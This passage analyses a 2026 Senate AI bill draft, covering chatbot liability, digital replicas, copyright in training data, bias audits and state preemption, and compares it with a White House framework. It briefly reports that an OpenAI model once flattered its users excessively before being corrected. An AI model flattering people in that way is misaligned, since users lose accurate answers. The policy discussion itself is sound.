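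The US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people, individually or in class actions, could sue. A claimant would normally have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. The draft does not cap damages. Its restrictions on developers' contracts would also cover terms that waive a user's rights or rule out a forum or procedure. These would probably include the clauses, common in online terms of service, that require private arbitration and forbid class actions.

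This duty depends less on federal officials than any other in the draft. A family could sue without waiting for the FTC, which might take years to write its chatbot safeguards if it is underfunded, or for an attorney general, who might have other priorities.

### Voices and likenesses

Title XII is the NO FAKES Act, which Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced with its lead sponsor, the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons. Roll Call credits the bill to Coons, while Blackburn's office counts it among the bills she has introduced.

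The act's right to control digital replicas would pass to a person's heirs and could last up to 70 years after death. Blackburn's draft would make three groups liable:

- people and companies that knowingly distribute an unauthorized replica;
- companies that knowingly distribute tools designed mainly to copy specific people without permission;
- online services that fail to take down a replica after receiving a valid notice.

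A company that sells a general voice generator would be liable if it advertised the product as a way to imitate a singer's voice without permission, but not just because a customer used it that way. Labeling the result as AI-generated would not be a defense. News reporting, documentaries, commentary and parody would generally be exempt.

No government agency would enforce the title. The person imitated could sue, as could their heirs, a child's parents or a musician's record company. A company would owe $25,000 for each song, video or other work containing the replica, or the victim's actual losses plus the company's profits if those came to more. For an online service that had made no good-faith effort to comply, the sum would be $5,000 for each copy or display, up to $750,000 per work, a limit reached after 150 copies or displays.

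### Copyrighted works in training

Under Title XV of Blackburn's draft, unauthorized copying to train or develop AI "shall not constitute fair use". Developers train models on enormous numbers of books, articles, songs and images, often without permission. Many of them rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing several factors, including its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. They were still considering whether AI training qualifies, and Title XV would settle the question in copyright owners' favor.

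The title creates no new penalty because the existing ones are already large. A copyright owner who registered a work in time can choose to receive between $750 and $30,000 for it without proving any loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A developer that trained a model on 100,000 registered books without permission could therefore owe between $75 million and $15 billion.

Smaller developers might have more trouble with Title XV's rule on *distillation*, which means training one model on the output of another. The draft would presume that the new model contains the copyrighted material used to train the old one. To escape liability, its developer would need "clear and convincing evidence" either that it used only authorized material or that the new model neither contains nor can reproduce any protected expression from the old model's training data. A startup that distilled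 another company's model might not know what was in that data.

Two other titles would help copyright owners discover and prevent copying. Title XIII is the TRAIN Act, sponsored by Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat. A songwriter who believed in good faith that a developer had trained a model on her songs could get a subpoena from a court clerk, and the developer would have to disclose which songs it had used. If the developer refused, a court would presume it had copied the songs unless it proved otherwise.

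Title XIV is Cantwell's COPIED Act. Starting two years after enactment, companies that sell tools for making digital content would have to let users attach information about where the content came from. The act would bar large platforms from removing that information, and would bar anyone from using content that carries it to train a commercial AI system without the owner's consent. The FTC, the states and owners could enforce these rules.

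### Audits for political bias

Title VIII would require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to hire an independent auditor each year to check for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation, and to send the results to the FTC. A system counts as high-risk if its use poses a significant risk to health, safety, rights or economic security, for example in hiring, education or policing. The FTC would decide which systems qualify.

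Blackburn's draft requires the audit and the report but does not prohibit the bias itself. A company whose hiring software marked down applicants who had volunteered for Republican campaigns would meet its duties under Title VIII by reporting this, and the title would not require it to change the software. The FTC might use the report to bring a case under another law, and the company might change the software to avoid embarrassment.

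The audits also became narrower between December and March. In December, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office described audits for discrimination based on "protected characteristics, including political affiliation", a category that normally includes race and sex. The March draft keeps political affiliation, adds viewpoint and drops the other characteristics.

Title VIII would also require AI companies above a size set by the FTC to give all their staff annual ethics training. Title XVI would address political bias differently, by requiring federal agencies to buy only language models developed to be truthful and ideologically neutral. This rule, which Trump had already imposed by executive order in July 2025, would not bind companies that do not sell to the government.

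### Job reports, data centers and Section 230

Title II, which comes from a Hawley bill of November 2025, would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. The Labor Department could extend the requirement to large private companies. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The Labor Secretary or anyone else could sue to enforce the requirement, but the penalties would go to the Treasury.

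Title XI would have the owners of data centers that draw at least 20 megawatts promise the Energy Department to pay for the power plants and grid connections the centers need, so that households do not have to. Latham & Watkins describes this as codifying the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which major AI companies had already made to the Trump administration. An owner that refused could lose federal grants, loans and tax incentives but would not be fined.

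Title III, taken from a bill by Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, would repeal Section 230. The repeal would not place a duty on AI companies, and it would probably affect social networks more than AI developers. It is doubtful that Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers, since the company's own system writes them.

### A companion chatbot from training to lawsuit

Suppose every part of the draft is in force, and a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it to build a companion app for adults.

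The company's duties would begin before training. It would become a covered developer under Title VI once it took steps to start a training run of that size, and the Energy Department could then ask it for information. It would also need permission for any copyrighted works in the training data. If it later found a problem with the data, it might have to retrain the model.

The company would have to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm when designing the app. Users of a companion app may well become dependent on it or talk to it about suicide, so the company would need to plan for both. It should keep a record of the safer designs it considered, because someone might argue in court that it should have chosen one of them. To offer a well-known actor's voice, it would need a written license that is signed by the actor or an authorized representative, describes the intended uses,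 and lasts no more than ten years.

The company could not launch the app unless it was complying with the federal evaluation program. If it launched without complying and kept the app available for 30 days, it would owe at least $30 million.

At sign-up, the company would have to verify each customer's age and turn away anyone under 18. The required disclosures would include a reminder at the start of a conversation that the companion is not human, and at least three more reminders if the conversation lasted two hours.

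Once the app was running, the company might also have to commission an annual audit for political bias, but only if the FTC decided that companion apps were high-risk. If the company were publicly traded, it would have to file quarterly reports on jobs. KOSA would probably not apply unless the app became mainly a place for users to share content with one another.

Suppose that a 16-year-old passes an AI companion's age check with his older brother's driver's license, and the companion encourages him to hurt himself, which he does. The company might not have broken Title V's ban on minors, because the ban requires it to exclude anyone its age check identifies as a minor, and this check identified him as an adult. A good check would protect the company from the $100,000 penalty, though the Justice Department could argue that the check was not good enough.

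The age check would not protect the company from other legal action. The FTC could investigate whether it had taken reasonable care. If employees had seen the companion encourage self-harm in testing and the company had launched it anyway, prosecutors could bring a criminal charge. The boy's parents could sue under Title VII, and the company probably could not force them into arbitration. They might argue that a safer design would have ended the conversation and given him a crisis line number. The Energy Department's evaluation of the model could be useful evidence, but much of the testing would be classified, so the parents might never see it.

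The result would be similar if the companion company had licensed the model from a larger developer. The company would still be the developer of the chatbot, with duties under Titles I, V and VII. The larger developer would have the main responsibility for the federal evaluation. The companion company might share that responsibility if its further training of the model counted as a substantial modification, a term that Title VI does not define.

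### The protections she had asked for in 2025

The March draft would give some protection to each of the three groups Blackburn said she was protecting when she abandoned the moratorium, but more to some than to others.

The draft would do the most for children and creators. It includes KOSA, which Blackburn had named in her condition, and the NO FAKES and COPIED Acts, which she had accused the Senate of failing to pass. The GUARD Act, the TRAIN Act and the rule on fair use would add further protections for these groups. The chatbot duty of care would also help them, although it protects everyone. Conservatives, for whom Blackburn had not named a bill in 2025, would get audits, but the draft would not ban anything the auditors might find.

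The federal evaluation program, job reports and data-center agreements have little to do with Senator Marsha Blackburn's objections to the moratorium. Her office lists all three under "Protecting Communities", the group she added to her slogan in December. The product liability title is harder to classify. Her office lists it under children, and some of the strongest cases might well involve them, but the title would also let a business sue over software that lost it money.

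She had also asked for an online privacy framework, but none of the draft's 17 titles is a general privacy law. Some contain narrower rules, such as the limits on what chatbot providers can do with age data. KOSA would let minors hide their personal information from other users and would restrict market research on them. It would also make social networks offer an algorithm that doesn't rely on users' personal data, though companies could keep collecting most of that data.

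The December plan would have let people sue companies that trained AI on their personal data without explicit consent, and Blackburn's summary of the plan defined "sensitive data". The March draft has neither. Its new rules on training data protect copyright owners, so a patient could not use them to object to a developer's use of his medical history.

Blackburn's draft defines "geolocation" by citing a definition that section 431 supposedly adds to the 1998 law on children's online privacy, but section 431 does not amend that law. The reference is probably left over from a package like the one the Senate passed in 2024, which combined KOSA with new privacy protections for children and teenagers. The March draft includes only KOSA, so an adult who wanted a chatbot company to delete years of private conversations would still have to rely on state law.

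## How the draft differs from the White House plan, and the objections from both sides

Two days after Blackburn released her draft, the Trump White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a four-page list of recommendations to Congress. The plan would override several kinds of state law that her draft would leave alone.

Blackburn says Trump asked her to write the legislation, but when the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, asked whether the White House supported her draft, a spokesperson mentioned only "productive conversations with legislators" (Mitchell, *Blackburn Releases Framework for AI Rulebook*, 2026). The White House did not tie its own plan to any bill, according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026).

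### Which state laws the White House would displace

The White House wants Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It says that states should not:

- regulate AI development at all;
- unduly burden the use of AI for an activity that would be lawful without AI;
- penalize AI developers when somebody else uses their models unlawfully.

States could still enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI companies, use zoning to decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI in areas such as policing and schools.

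The White House does not define "undue," which was also the key word in the burden test that helped end Blackburn's deal with Cruz in 2025.

The White House plan would almost certainly preempt California's SB 53, because that law regulates only AI development. The White House does not propose similar federal duties to replace it. It asks only that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand the most advanced models and plan for the risks, partly by consulting the models' developers. For those developers, the plan would therefore amount to what Blackburn calls AI amnesty.

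Colorado's SB 26-189 would be in doubt because it burdens an activity that is lawful without AI. It requires employers to notify applicants when they use AI to read job applications, but not when they read them by hand. Colorado would answer that the notice is not an *undue* burden.

The ELVIS Act would also be less secure under the White House plan than under Blackburn's draft. The maker of a voice-cloning app could argue that Tennessee was penalizing it for what its customers did. Tennessee could reply that the act punishes the maker's own decision to distribute a tool built mainly for unauthorized imitation. The White House suggests that Congress consider a federal law on digital replicas, but it does not say whether that law should override state ones.

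Whether New York's ban on unsafe chatbot features would survive the White House plan depends on an ambiguous phrase. The White House would exempt laws of general applicability, "including particular laws to protect children". If "particular laws" includes laws written for chatbots, the ban would survive. But elsewhere the White House refers to states' "generally applicable laws protecting children" and gives the example of bans on child sexual abuse material, which apply whether or not someone used AI. That suggests a narrower exemption that would not cover a law about chatbots alone.

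*White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists child-safety laws among those the White House would preserve, without that qualification. A good argument for this broader reading is that Trump's executive order had told his advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state child-safety laws, so on the narrow reading they did not follow their instructions. Congress would have to settle the question when it wrote a bill.

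### Different duties for AI companies

Alston & Bird, another law firm, thought Blackburn's draft generally reflected the White House's priorities except on copyright, developer liability and Section 230. That fairly describes the topics the two documents cover, but those three exceptions account for much of what the draft could cost technology companies.

The two plans conflict on copyright. The White House believes that training AI on copyrighted works is legal, but it acknowledges that others disagree and wants Congress to leave the question to the courts. Title XV of Blackburn's draft would settle it in copyright owners' favor. The White House would let owners bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, as long as Congress did not say when a company needs a license. Songwriters would then have little leverage until a court ruled that developers had to pay them.

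The White House warns Congress against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) notes that the administration did not adopt Blackburn's proposals to repeal Section 230, impose strict product liability or require audits. Under the White House plan, a family whose child was harmed by a chatbot could still sue for negligence under generally applicable state law, but would not get the new federal right to sue that Blackburn proposes.

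The White House plan would require less of companies on child safety than the draft would. Companies whose AI services minors are likely to use would have to add features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Parents would get tools to control privacy, screen time and content. Companies would also have to check users' ages, though a parent's statement of the child's age might be enough.

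The White House opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI and prefers existing regulators and industry-led standards. Blackburn's draft gives the work to the FTC and other existing agencies, so it would not itself create such a body. But it would require the Energy Department to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licenses and a new agency. The department would also develop options, "including potential nationalization", in case *superintelligence* seemed likely to arise. The draft uses that term for AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks and might escape their control.

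| Subject | White House framework | Blackburn's March draft |
|---|---|---|
| State laws on AI development | Preempt them | Leave them in force unless they conflict with the draft |
| State child-safety laws | Spare generally applicable ones; unclear for laws written for AI | Let states protect minors more strongly |
| Safety duties to minors | Parental controls; features that reduce exploitation and self-harm | Duties of care for platforms and chatbot developers; no AI companions for minors |
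| Age checks | Commercially reasonable; may rely on a parent's word | Government ID or another reliable method |
| Developer liability | Avoid open-ended liability; no state penalties for others' misuse | Federal right to sue, including strict liability |
| Section 230 | Not mentioned | Repeal after two years |
| Training on copyrighted works | Leave to the courts | Not fair use without permission |
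| Digital replicas | Consider a federal law | Create a federal right |
| Political bias | Stop the government from pressuring AI providers | Audit high-risk systems; restrict what agencies buy |
| Most advanced models | Build expertise in security agencies | Require developers to join a federal testing program |
| New regulators | No new rulemaking body | None at first; Energy Department could recommend one |
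| Effects on jobs | Study them | Require quarterly reports, with penalties |

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

The biggest disagreement for the states is whether they could set stricter rules than Congress. Suppose Congress let chatbot companies rely on a parent's word about a child's age, and Ohio then found that children were answering for their parents. Ohio could require better proof if the federal rule were a floor, but if it were a ceiling, Ohio would have to persuade Congress to change it for the whole country. A company would prefer the ceiling because it could build one age check and use it everywhere.

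*This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook* (Mitchell, 2026), an April 17 article based on an interview with Blackburn, says that her bill sets a floor for child safety while the White House framework sets a ceiling. That description fits Blackburn's draft, but the White House plan is harder to label because its child-safety exemption is ambiguous. On AI development, the plan goes further than a ceiling usually does, because it would stop states from regulating but set no federal standard.

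The words "floor" and "ceiling" are Mitchell's. Mitchell reports that Blackburn wants states to be able to add protections for children, but Blackburn's quoted remarks are about what companies should have to do. She said her red lines were strong protections for children through the Senate version of KOSA and the GUARD Act. She objected to a House version of KOSA because it "deletes a duty of care and the product safety standards".

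The House Energy and Commerce Committee had advanced that version in February. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, notes that House Republicans removed the duty of care and expanded the preemption language. If Congress passed the two bills Blackburn named as red lines as they appear in her draft, both would set minimum standards that states could exceed. But a negotiator could keep the duty of care and bar states from going further, and her stated red lines did not clearly rule that out.

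Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who works on children's online safety in the House, was more explicit. She told Mitchell she would prefer "a floor rather than a ceiling" because states can respond to parents' concerns much faster than the federal government. Ariel Fox Johnson, the children's privacy lawyer whom Duball interviewed, had not expected a floor in the draft. She suggested that a ceiling might be very difficult to achieve on children's issues, given how many laws the states had passed and how few Congress had.

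Blackburn also disagreed with the White House about who should be responsible for children's safety. Mitchell writes that Blackburn puts that obligation on chatbot developers, while the White House puts it on parents. This exaggerates the difference a little, since the White House would require some safety features. But the White House does not propose a general duty to prevent harm, so a company that added the required features would have met its obligations.

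Some House members had told Blackburn that a duty of care would infringe free speech. She replied that protecting children does not, and pointed to recent court findings in New Mexico and Los Angeles that social media companies had harmed children's mental health. Those findings support her claim that a product's design can be dangerous, but neither court was ruling on KOSA, so they don't show that it would survive a First Amendment challenge.

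### Too much regulation

Free-market groups attacked the draft soon after its release. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Profile in Cowardice* (2026) calls it a "blueprint for expansive federal control" and prefers the White House plan. It objects that KOSA's duty of care covers "undefined harms". This is wrong, because KOSA lists the harms. The criticism would be fair if applied to section 101, which creates a separate duty for chatbot developers without listing the harms it covers.

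The alliance also fears that without Section 230, websites would either stop moderating what users post or remove far more of it. This is a serious objection to Title III, and senators seem to share some of the concern. According to Lennett, members of both parties appeared hesitant to repeal the law at a hearing held the day Blackburn released her draft. Blackburn could drop the repeal without weakening most of the duties on AI developers, because Section 230 probably doesn't protect what a company's own chatbot says.

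The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a duty of care makes little sense for AI products whose behavior developers can't fully predict. OpenAI, for example, once released a model that flattered its users excessively, and corrected it after learning of the problem from users. Cato thinks Blackburn's draft would force companies to delay such releases while China went ahead.

I doubt that section 101 would have this effect. It requires companies to take reasonable care against foreseeable harms both when they design a chatbot and when they operate it. A company would have a good defense if it watched for problems and fixed them quickly, and a weaker one if it ignored a problem already known in the industry, as flattery now is.

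Cato's point about unpredictability has more force against Title VII, which would allow some claims even when a developer had taken every possible care. The title defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not defeat a claim just by showing that it had not expected the behavior. Cato also warns that startups would struggle to pay for lawsuits even if they won. Title VII has no exemption for small companies, so Blackburn would need to add one to meet that objection, but it would give people harmed by a startup's product less protection than people harmed by Google's.

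Two of Cato's other criticisms misdescribe the draft. Cato discusses the fine for chatbots that encourage suicide or violence without mentioning that it applies only if the company knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it. That requirement should protect companies whose chatbots give ordinary self-defense advice, though a cautious company might still block too much because the draft does not define "encourages". Cato also says that the audits for political bias would compel companies to train their models in certain ways, but companies would only have to commission the audits and report the results. Cato makes a stronger point when it warns that officials could use those results to pressure a company whose views they disliked. The White House plan calls for Congress to prevent this kind of pressure.

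Calli Schroder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center criticized the draft from the other side. She told Duball that it suffers from being written to appeal to both Trump and people worried about AI's harms. She also said it covers so many parts of the technology that it fails to deal meaningfully with AI's problems and instead "enshrines industry interests". Her charge about industry doesn't fit well with the product liability and copyright titles, which AI companies have good reason to oppose. Her claim that the draft leaves problems unsolved is stronger, since it contains no general privacy law.

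### Too little uniformity

The Free State Foundation (2026), which supports the White House's recommendation on preemption, wants a federal framework that "supplants the growing patchwork of state laws" and avoids heavy-handed rules written in advance. Blackburn's draft would do neither, because it would add a large body of federal rules and leave most state rules in place.

Lawyers who advise AI companies noticed this quickly. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* warns clients not to assume that they could end their state AI compliance programs. Brenda Leong of ZwillGen told Duball that companies in Colorado, Illinois and New York should expect those states' rules to remain in force. Leong relied on a broad reading of section 1701, but most of those laws would survive under the narrower reading too.

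The Taxpayers Protection Alliance cites a New York bill, S7263, as an example of the patchwork it wants Congress to end. The bill would make AI developers liable when their models give advice that belongs to licensed professions such as law and medicine. Blackburn's draft doesn't clearly preempt such a law, but the White House plan might not either. The plan protects activities that would be lawful without AI, which excludes practicing medicine without a license. New York could also argue that the bill penalizes developers for their own models' advice rather than for a third party's conduct.

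The objection about uniformity is correct, and Blackburn's draft does not resolve it. She told Mitchell that her bill was a "starting point" and that Congress would have to make "additions and subtractions". Supporters of uniform rules could reasonably hope that one addition would be a stronger preemption clause.

### Objections from defenders of state law

On the day the White House published its plan, Don Beyer and 33 other House Democrats introduced the *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026). Its one operative sentence would cancel Trump's December executive order and forbid spending federal money to carry it out. Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Chris Murphy of Connecticut introduced a Senate version. In *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, Murphy's office presents the Senate bill as a way to stop the government from withholding federal funds from states, and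 links it to the White House's renewed call for preemption.

The GUARDRAILS Act does not mention Blackburn's draft, and it is unclear whether the act's sponsors took a position on it. The act would not prevent Congress from preempting state laws, so in principle Congress could pass both. The main conflict is political, since Blackburn says her draft would codify the order that the Democrats want to repeal.

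Blackburn and the Democrats are closer on substance than that suggests. A November 2025 letter published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), one of the act's lead sponsors, called it irresponsible to stop states from acting "when there are no meaningful federal protections in place". Blackburn had made the same argument against the moratorium. A Democrat who accepted that argument could support the minimum child-safety standards in her draft, though perhaps not the audits for political bias.

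State officials likewise aimed most of their criticism at the White House. The Daily Herald quotes a spokesperson for Governor Newsom as saying, "Yet again, Donald Trump is trying to gut laws in California." Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers in other states with leading AI laws also objected. Earlier in March, more than 50 Republican state lawmakers had written to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about federal interference. Lennett explains that their letter followed the administration's attempt to stop a Utah bill that would require AI developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. Blackburn's draft would probably leave Utah free to pass that bill, while the White House would treat at least part of the bill as regulation of AI development.

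Some conservatives attacked Blackburn's draft by name. In the magazine *The New American*, Kyrylenko (2026) complained that the draft's full title describes state regulation as "chaos" but the same activity as "unifying" when Washington does it. This is a fair criticism of the title and of Blackburn's slogan about one rulebook, but it is mostly wrong as a prediction of what would happen to state laws, since the draft would override so few of them. Still, a clause that lets states regulate AI too would not reassure someone who thinks Congress should not regulate it at all.

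### Who endorsed the draft

On April 22, Blackburn published *What They Are Saying* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2026), a list of supporters that quotes 22 organizations and a former FBI agent. She chose the quotations and shortened some, so they are better evidence of what she wanted to advertise than of her supporters' full views.

Ten of the 23 represent songwriters, authors, studios, publishers or other copyright owners. Several singled out the rule against unlicensed AI training. David Israelite of the National Music Publishers' Association said it would protect songwriters from "fake fair use arguments". The Recording Industry Association of America also praised the protections against voice clones.

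Children's advocates mostly praised KOSA and the GUARD Act. Maurine Molak, who co-founded the group ParentsSOS after losing her son David to online harms, called KOSA "the gold standard" for protecting children from social media. Donna Rice Hughes of Enough Is Enough welcomed private individuals' right to sue AI developers. Groups concerned with advanced AI preferred other provisions. The AI Policy Network supported the Energy Department's testing program, and the Alliance for Secure AI mentioned testing, accountability and the reports on jobs.

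Some of these statements fall short of full endorsement. The Alliance for Secure AI called the provisions it liked "a strong starting point for bipartisan negotiation". The Motion Picture Association thanked Blackburn for her commitment to creative industries but did not name any part of the draft it supported.

Few of her supporters mentioned preemption. The Alliance for a Better Future said the draft handled the subject "with care and thoughtfulness". Mike Davis praised the goal of ending "the 50-state patchwork", as he had in December, although the draft would leave most of it in place.

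Blackburn also says in her announcement that her bill would meet the "six key objectives" of the White House framework. The framework has seven parts, and her list omits preemption. She may have counted it separately, since she also says that Trump wants "one rulebook". But her draft comes closer to meeting the six objectives she lists than to meeting the one on preemption.

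## Preemption as a bargaining term in the 2026 negotiations

Blackburn's March draft contained almost none of the preemption the White House wanted. Within three months she was negotiating over how much to add and what to get in return. On June 8, 2026, Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* reported that the White House wanted to preempt some state AI laws and, in exchange, would support technology bills that members of Congress wanted. Blackburn's spokesperson said that she was leading the talks and that the package included the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and "age verification requirements".

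*Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on June 17 that Blackburn would soon introduce the deal as a bill, and added the App Store Accountability Act to the list. That act would require app stores, chiefly Apple's and Google's, to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. The spokesperson did not mention the GUARD Act, which Blackburn had named as a red line in April, though "age verification requirements" could have covered its age checks.

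### "Not blanket pre-emption"

The spokesperson told Axios that the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". A package could fit that description and still preempt most state AI laws. The 2025 moratorium was not blanket preemption either, because it exempted generally applicable laws, and the White House framework would let states keep their zoning rules and at least some child-safety laws.

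The statement did not identify any law that would survive. If the White House got what it had asked for in March, California's SB 53 would be the most vulnerable, because it regulates AI development. New York's ban on unsafe chatbot features would have a better chance of surviving, since the spokesperson mentioned child safety. The survival of Tennessee's ELVIS Act would depend on whether the package kept the March draft's exemption for existing claims over digital replicas.

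It is also unclear how long the preemption would last. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) gives the length as three years, citing Axios. But Axios gave that figure only for a separate House bill, so Stan may have confused the two.

### What each side would gain and give up

The White House would gain a federal limit on state AI laws, which supporters had twice failed to get through Congress in 2025. It would also gain Blackburn's support, which Axios considered key to passing the package. She had led the vote against the moratorium, so her backing would make it easier for other Republicans to accept preemption.

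In return, the White House would have to accept KOSA's duty of care, which its framework did not propose. The framework warned against "open-ended liability", but this concession would be limited, because only the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the duty and the president appoints the commissioners. The product liability title in Blackburn's March draft would have been much harder for the White House to accept, because it would have let any injured person sue.

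Blackburn would gain help in the House, where KOSA had stalled, in exchange for accepting preemption of an unspecified set of state laws. She also seems to have been willing to drop much of her own draft, since her spokesperson did not mention the product liability title, the ban on unlicensed AI training, the chatbot duty of care or the federal testing program.

The companies freed from state law would not necessarily be the ones that took on federal duties. KOSA and the App Store Accountability Act would mainly regulate online platforms and app stores. A company like Google would be freed from state law but would also take on federal duties. A developer that sold only an advanced model would be freed from SB 53's duties on catastrophic risk without taking on a federal duty on that subject, unless the package contained an unreported one.

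The package as a whole would not be an "AI amnesty" by Blackburn's definition, because it would create several federal duties, but its treatment of catastrophic risk probably would be. Her definition leaves open whether protecting children on Instagram is an acceptable trade for lifting California's rules on models that might help someone build a biological weapon.

### How the terms compare with her earlier proposals

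| | 2025 deal with Cruz | March 2026 draft | June 2026 package, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Most laws regulating AI, in states that took new federal money | Almost none | "Some" AI laws, not identified |
| Duration | Five years | No limit | Not disclosed |
| Federal duties in return | None | Duties across most of the AI industry | KOSA, NO FAKES Act, age checks |
| State likeness laws | Exempt if they passed the burden test | Existing claims exempt | Not disclosed |
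| Senate votes needed | Simple majority | 60 | 60 |

Unlike the 2025 deal, the June package would put preemption and federal protections in one statute. The March draft also created federal duties, but it preempted so little state law that the White House had little reason to accept those duties in exchange.

Because of the 60-vote requirement, Blackburn and the White House needed Democratic votes in 2026, whereas Cruz had needed only Republicans in 2025. Democrats had voted for KOSA in large numbers but mostly opposed preemption. A Democrat would need to know which state laws would be preempted to decide whether KOSA was worth losing them.

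### Objections to the exchange

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws separately from legislation on child safety and digital replicas. Ash Johnson, a senior policy manager there, said that pairing the subjects "could sabotage the ongoing debate surrounding each of these issues". Johnson argued that Congress should keep working on child safety and digital replicas because the bills on those subjects had flaws that would hinder innovation. In ITIF's view, existing laws are flexible enough to govern AI in the meantime.

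Johnson is right that pairing forces legislators to accept provisions they would reject separately, but that is also its purpose. Two attempts at preemption had already failed in 2025, and ITIF did not explain why a third would succeed with nothing offered in return.

The bills Blackburn wanted from the exchange might have done better on their own. The Daily Signal had earlier reported one observer's view that KOSA and the GUARD Act might have enough support to pass both chambers if Congress took them out of her larger draft. If so, she would be conceding preemption for votes she could get without it. But the House's handling of KOSA that summer suggests that at least the version with a duty of care lacked that support.

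Free-speech groups also objected to the package, according to Stan. Opponents of KOSA have long argued that platforms that could be penalized for harming minors would take down lawful posts about subjects such as eating disorders, including posts meant to help. KOSA would partly address this objection by letting minors search for such material. This would not protect posts that platforms recommend, and a cautious company might stop recommending anything on the subject.

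Age checks raise a different problem, because adults have to prove their age too. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites, but that case concerned material that states can legally keep from minors. An app store check would also apply to someone downloading a newspaper's app, so the Texas decision does not settle whether courts would uphold it.

Some conservatives, including a leader Mitchell quotes anonymously, had reservations about possible compromises on preemption. The leader still called the package the White House's "last shot" at winning over part of "the populist AI revolt".

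### The July meeting with Trump

Blackburn and Cruz took the proposal to the Oval Office on July 20 but left without Trump's final endorsement, as Duball (2026) reports in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. Blackburn said afterwards that Trump understood that federal standards were "absolutely imperative before the end of this Congress". She promised to keep building bipartisan support and to get the agreement "across the finish line before the end of the year".

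Cruz's position was less clear. Anonymous sources told Politico that he doubted the package could pass the Senate, but Punchbowl News later reported that he would back it. His support mattered because he decides which bills the Commerce Committee takes up. Duball thought Cruz would probably need the administration's approval before he could confidently bring the package to a *markup*, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill. Cruz had reportedly considered holding a markup of AI bills on July 29. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, he called it off, saying he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation.

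Duball attributes part of Trump's and Cruz's apparent reluctance to the House, which was working on both halves of Blackburn's exchange separately.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. For three years, it would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office lists exemptions for generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI.

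The federal duties closely resemble SB 53's, including the revenue threshold for large developers and the deadlines for reporting safety incidents. The draft would go further than SB 53 by requiring large developers to hire federally licensed auditors and by allowing fines of up to $1 million per day, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. State attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

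Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would preempt state laws including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarking AI content.

For SB 53, this would replace the state's duties with similar federal ones, which is close to what Blackburn proposed in December 2025 and dropped in March. The federal rules it creates match the state rules it preempts more closely than those in her June package appear to. When the preemption expired, states could legislate on AI development again. Until then, California could not enact Governor Newsom's November proposals for state safety standards and emergency shutdowns, because they would also regulate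 development.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turns a floor "into a federal ceiling". His description is accurate for laws on AI development. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had praised parts of Blackburn's March draft, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He pointed out that states had done more on child safety and consumer protection than the draft would. But most of those state laws concern how companies use or deploy AI, so the draft would leave them in force.

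Carson and Steinhauser have a stronger case where development and deployment are hard to separate. Suppose New York fined a company because its chatbot flattered a 15-year-old. The company might have to retrain the model to stop the flattery, and could argue that New York was regulating development. The state would answer that its law covers what the finished product does, not how to build it. The word "specifically" in the preemption clause favors New York, but the company could still raise the argument in court.

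Blackburn does not appear to have taken a public position on the Obernolte-Trahan draft. Axios concluded that her talks with the White House made the draft an unlikely vehicle for AI policy in that Congress.

### The House child-safety package

In early summer the House passed its own package of child-safety bills, led by a version of KOSA that omitted the duty of care. Duball explains that this omission is largely why it lacked support in the Senate. Blackburn had already rejected a House version in April for the same reason.

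The package's effect on state law was just as contentious, since House Republicans had expanded KOSA's preemption language in February. States had much to lose from a broad clause, as legislators in 27 states had introduced hundreds of online child-safety bills in the first half of 2026, according to *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (Thayer, 2026), an opinion article in the Daily Signal. A new state duty of care for platforms would be an obvious target for preemption claims, because a company could argue that Congress had considered such a duty and left it out.

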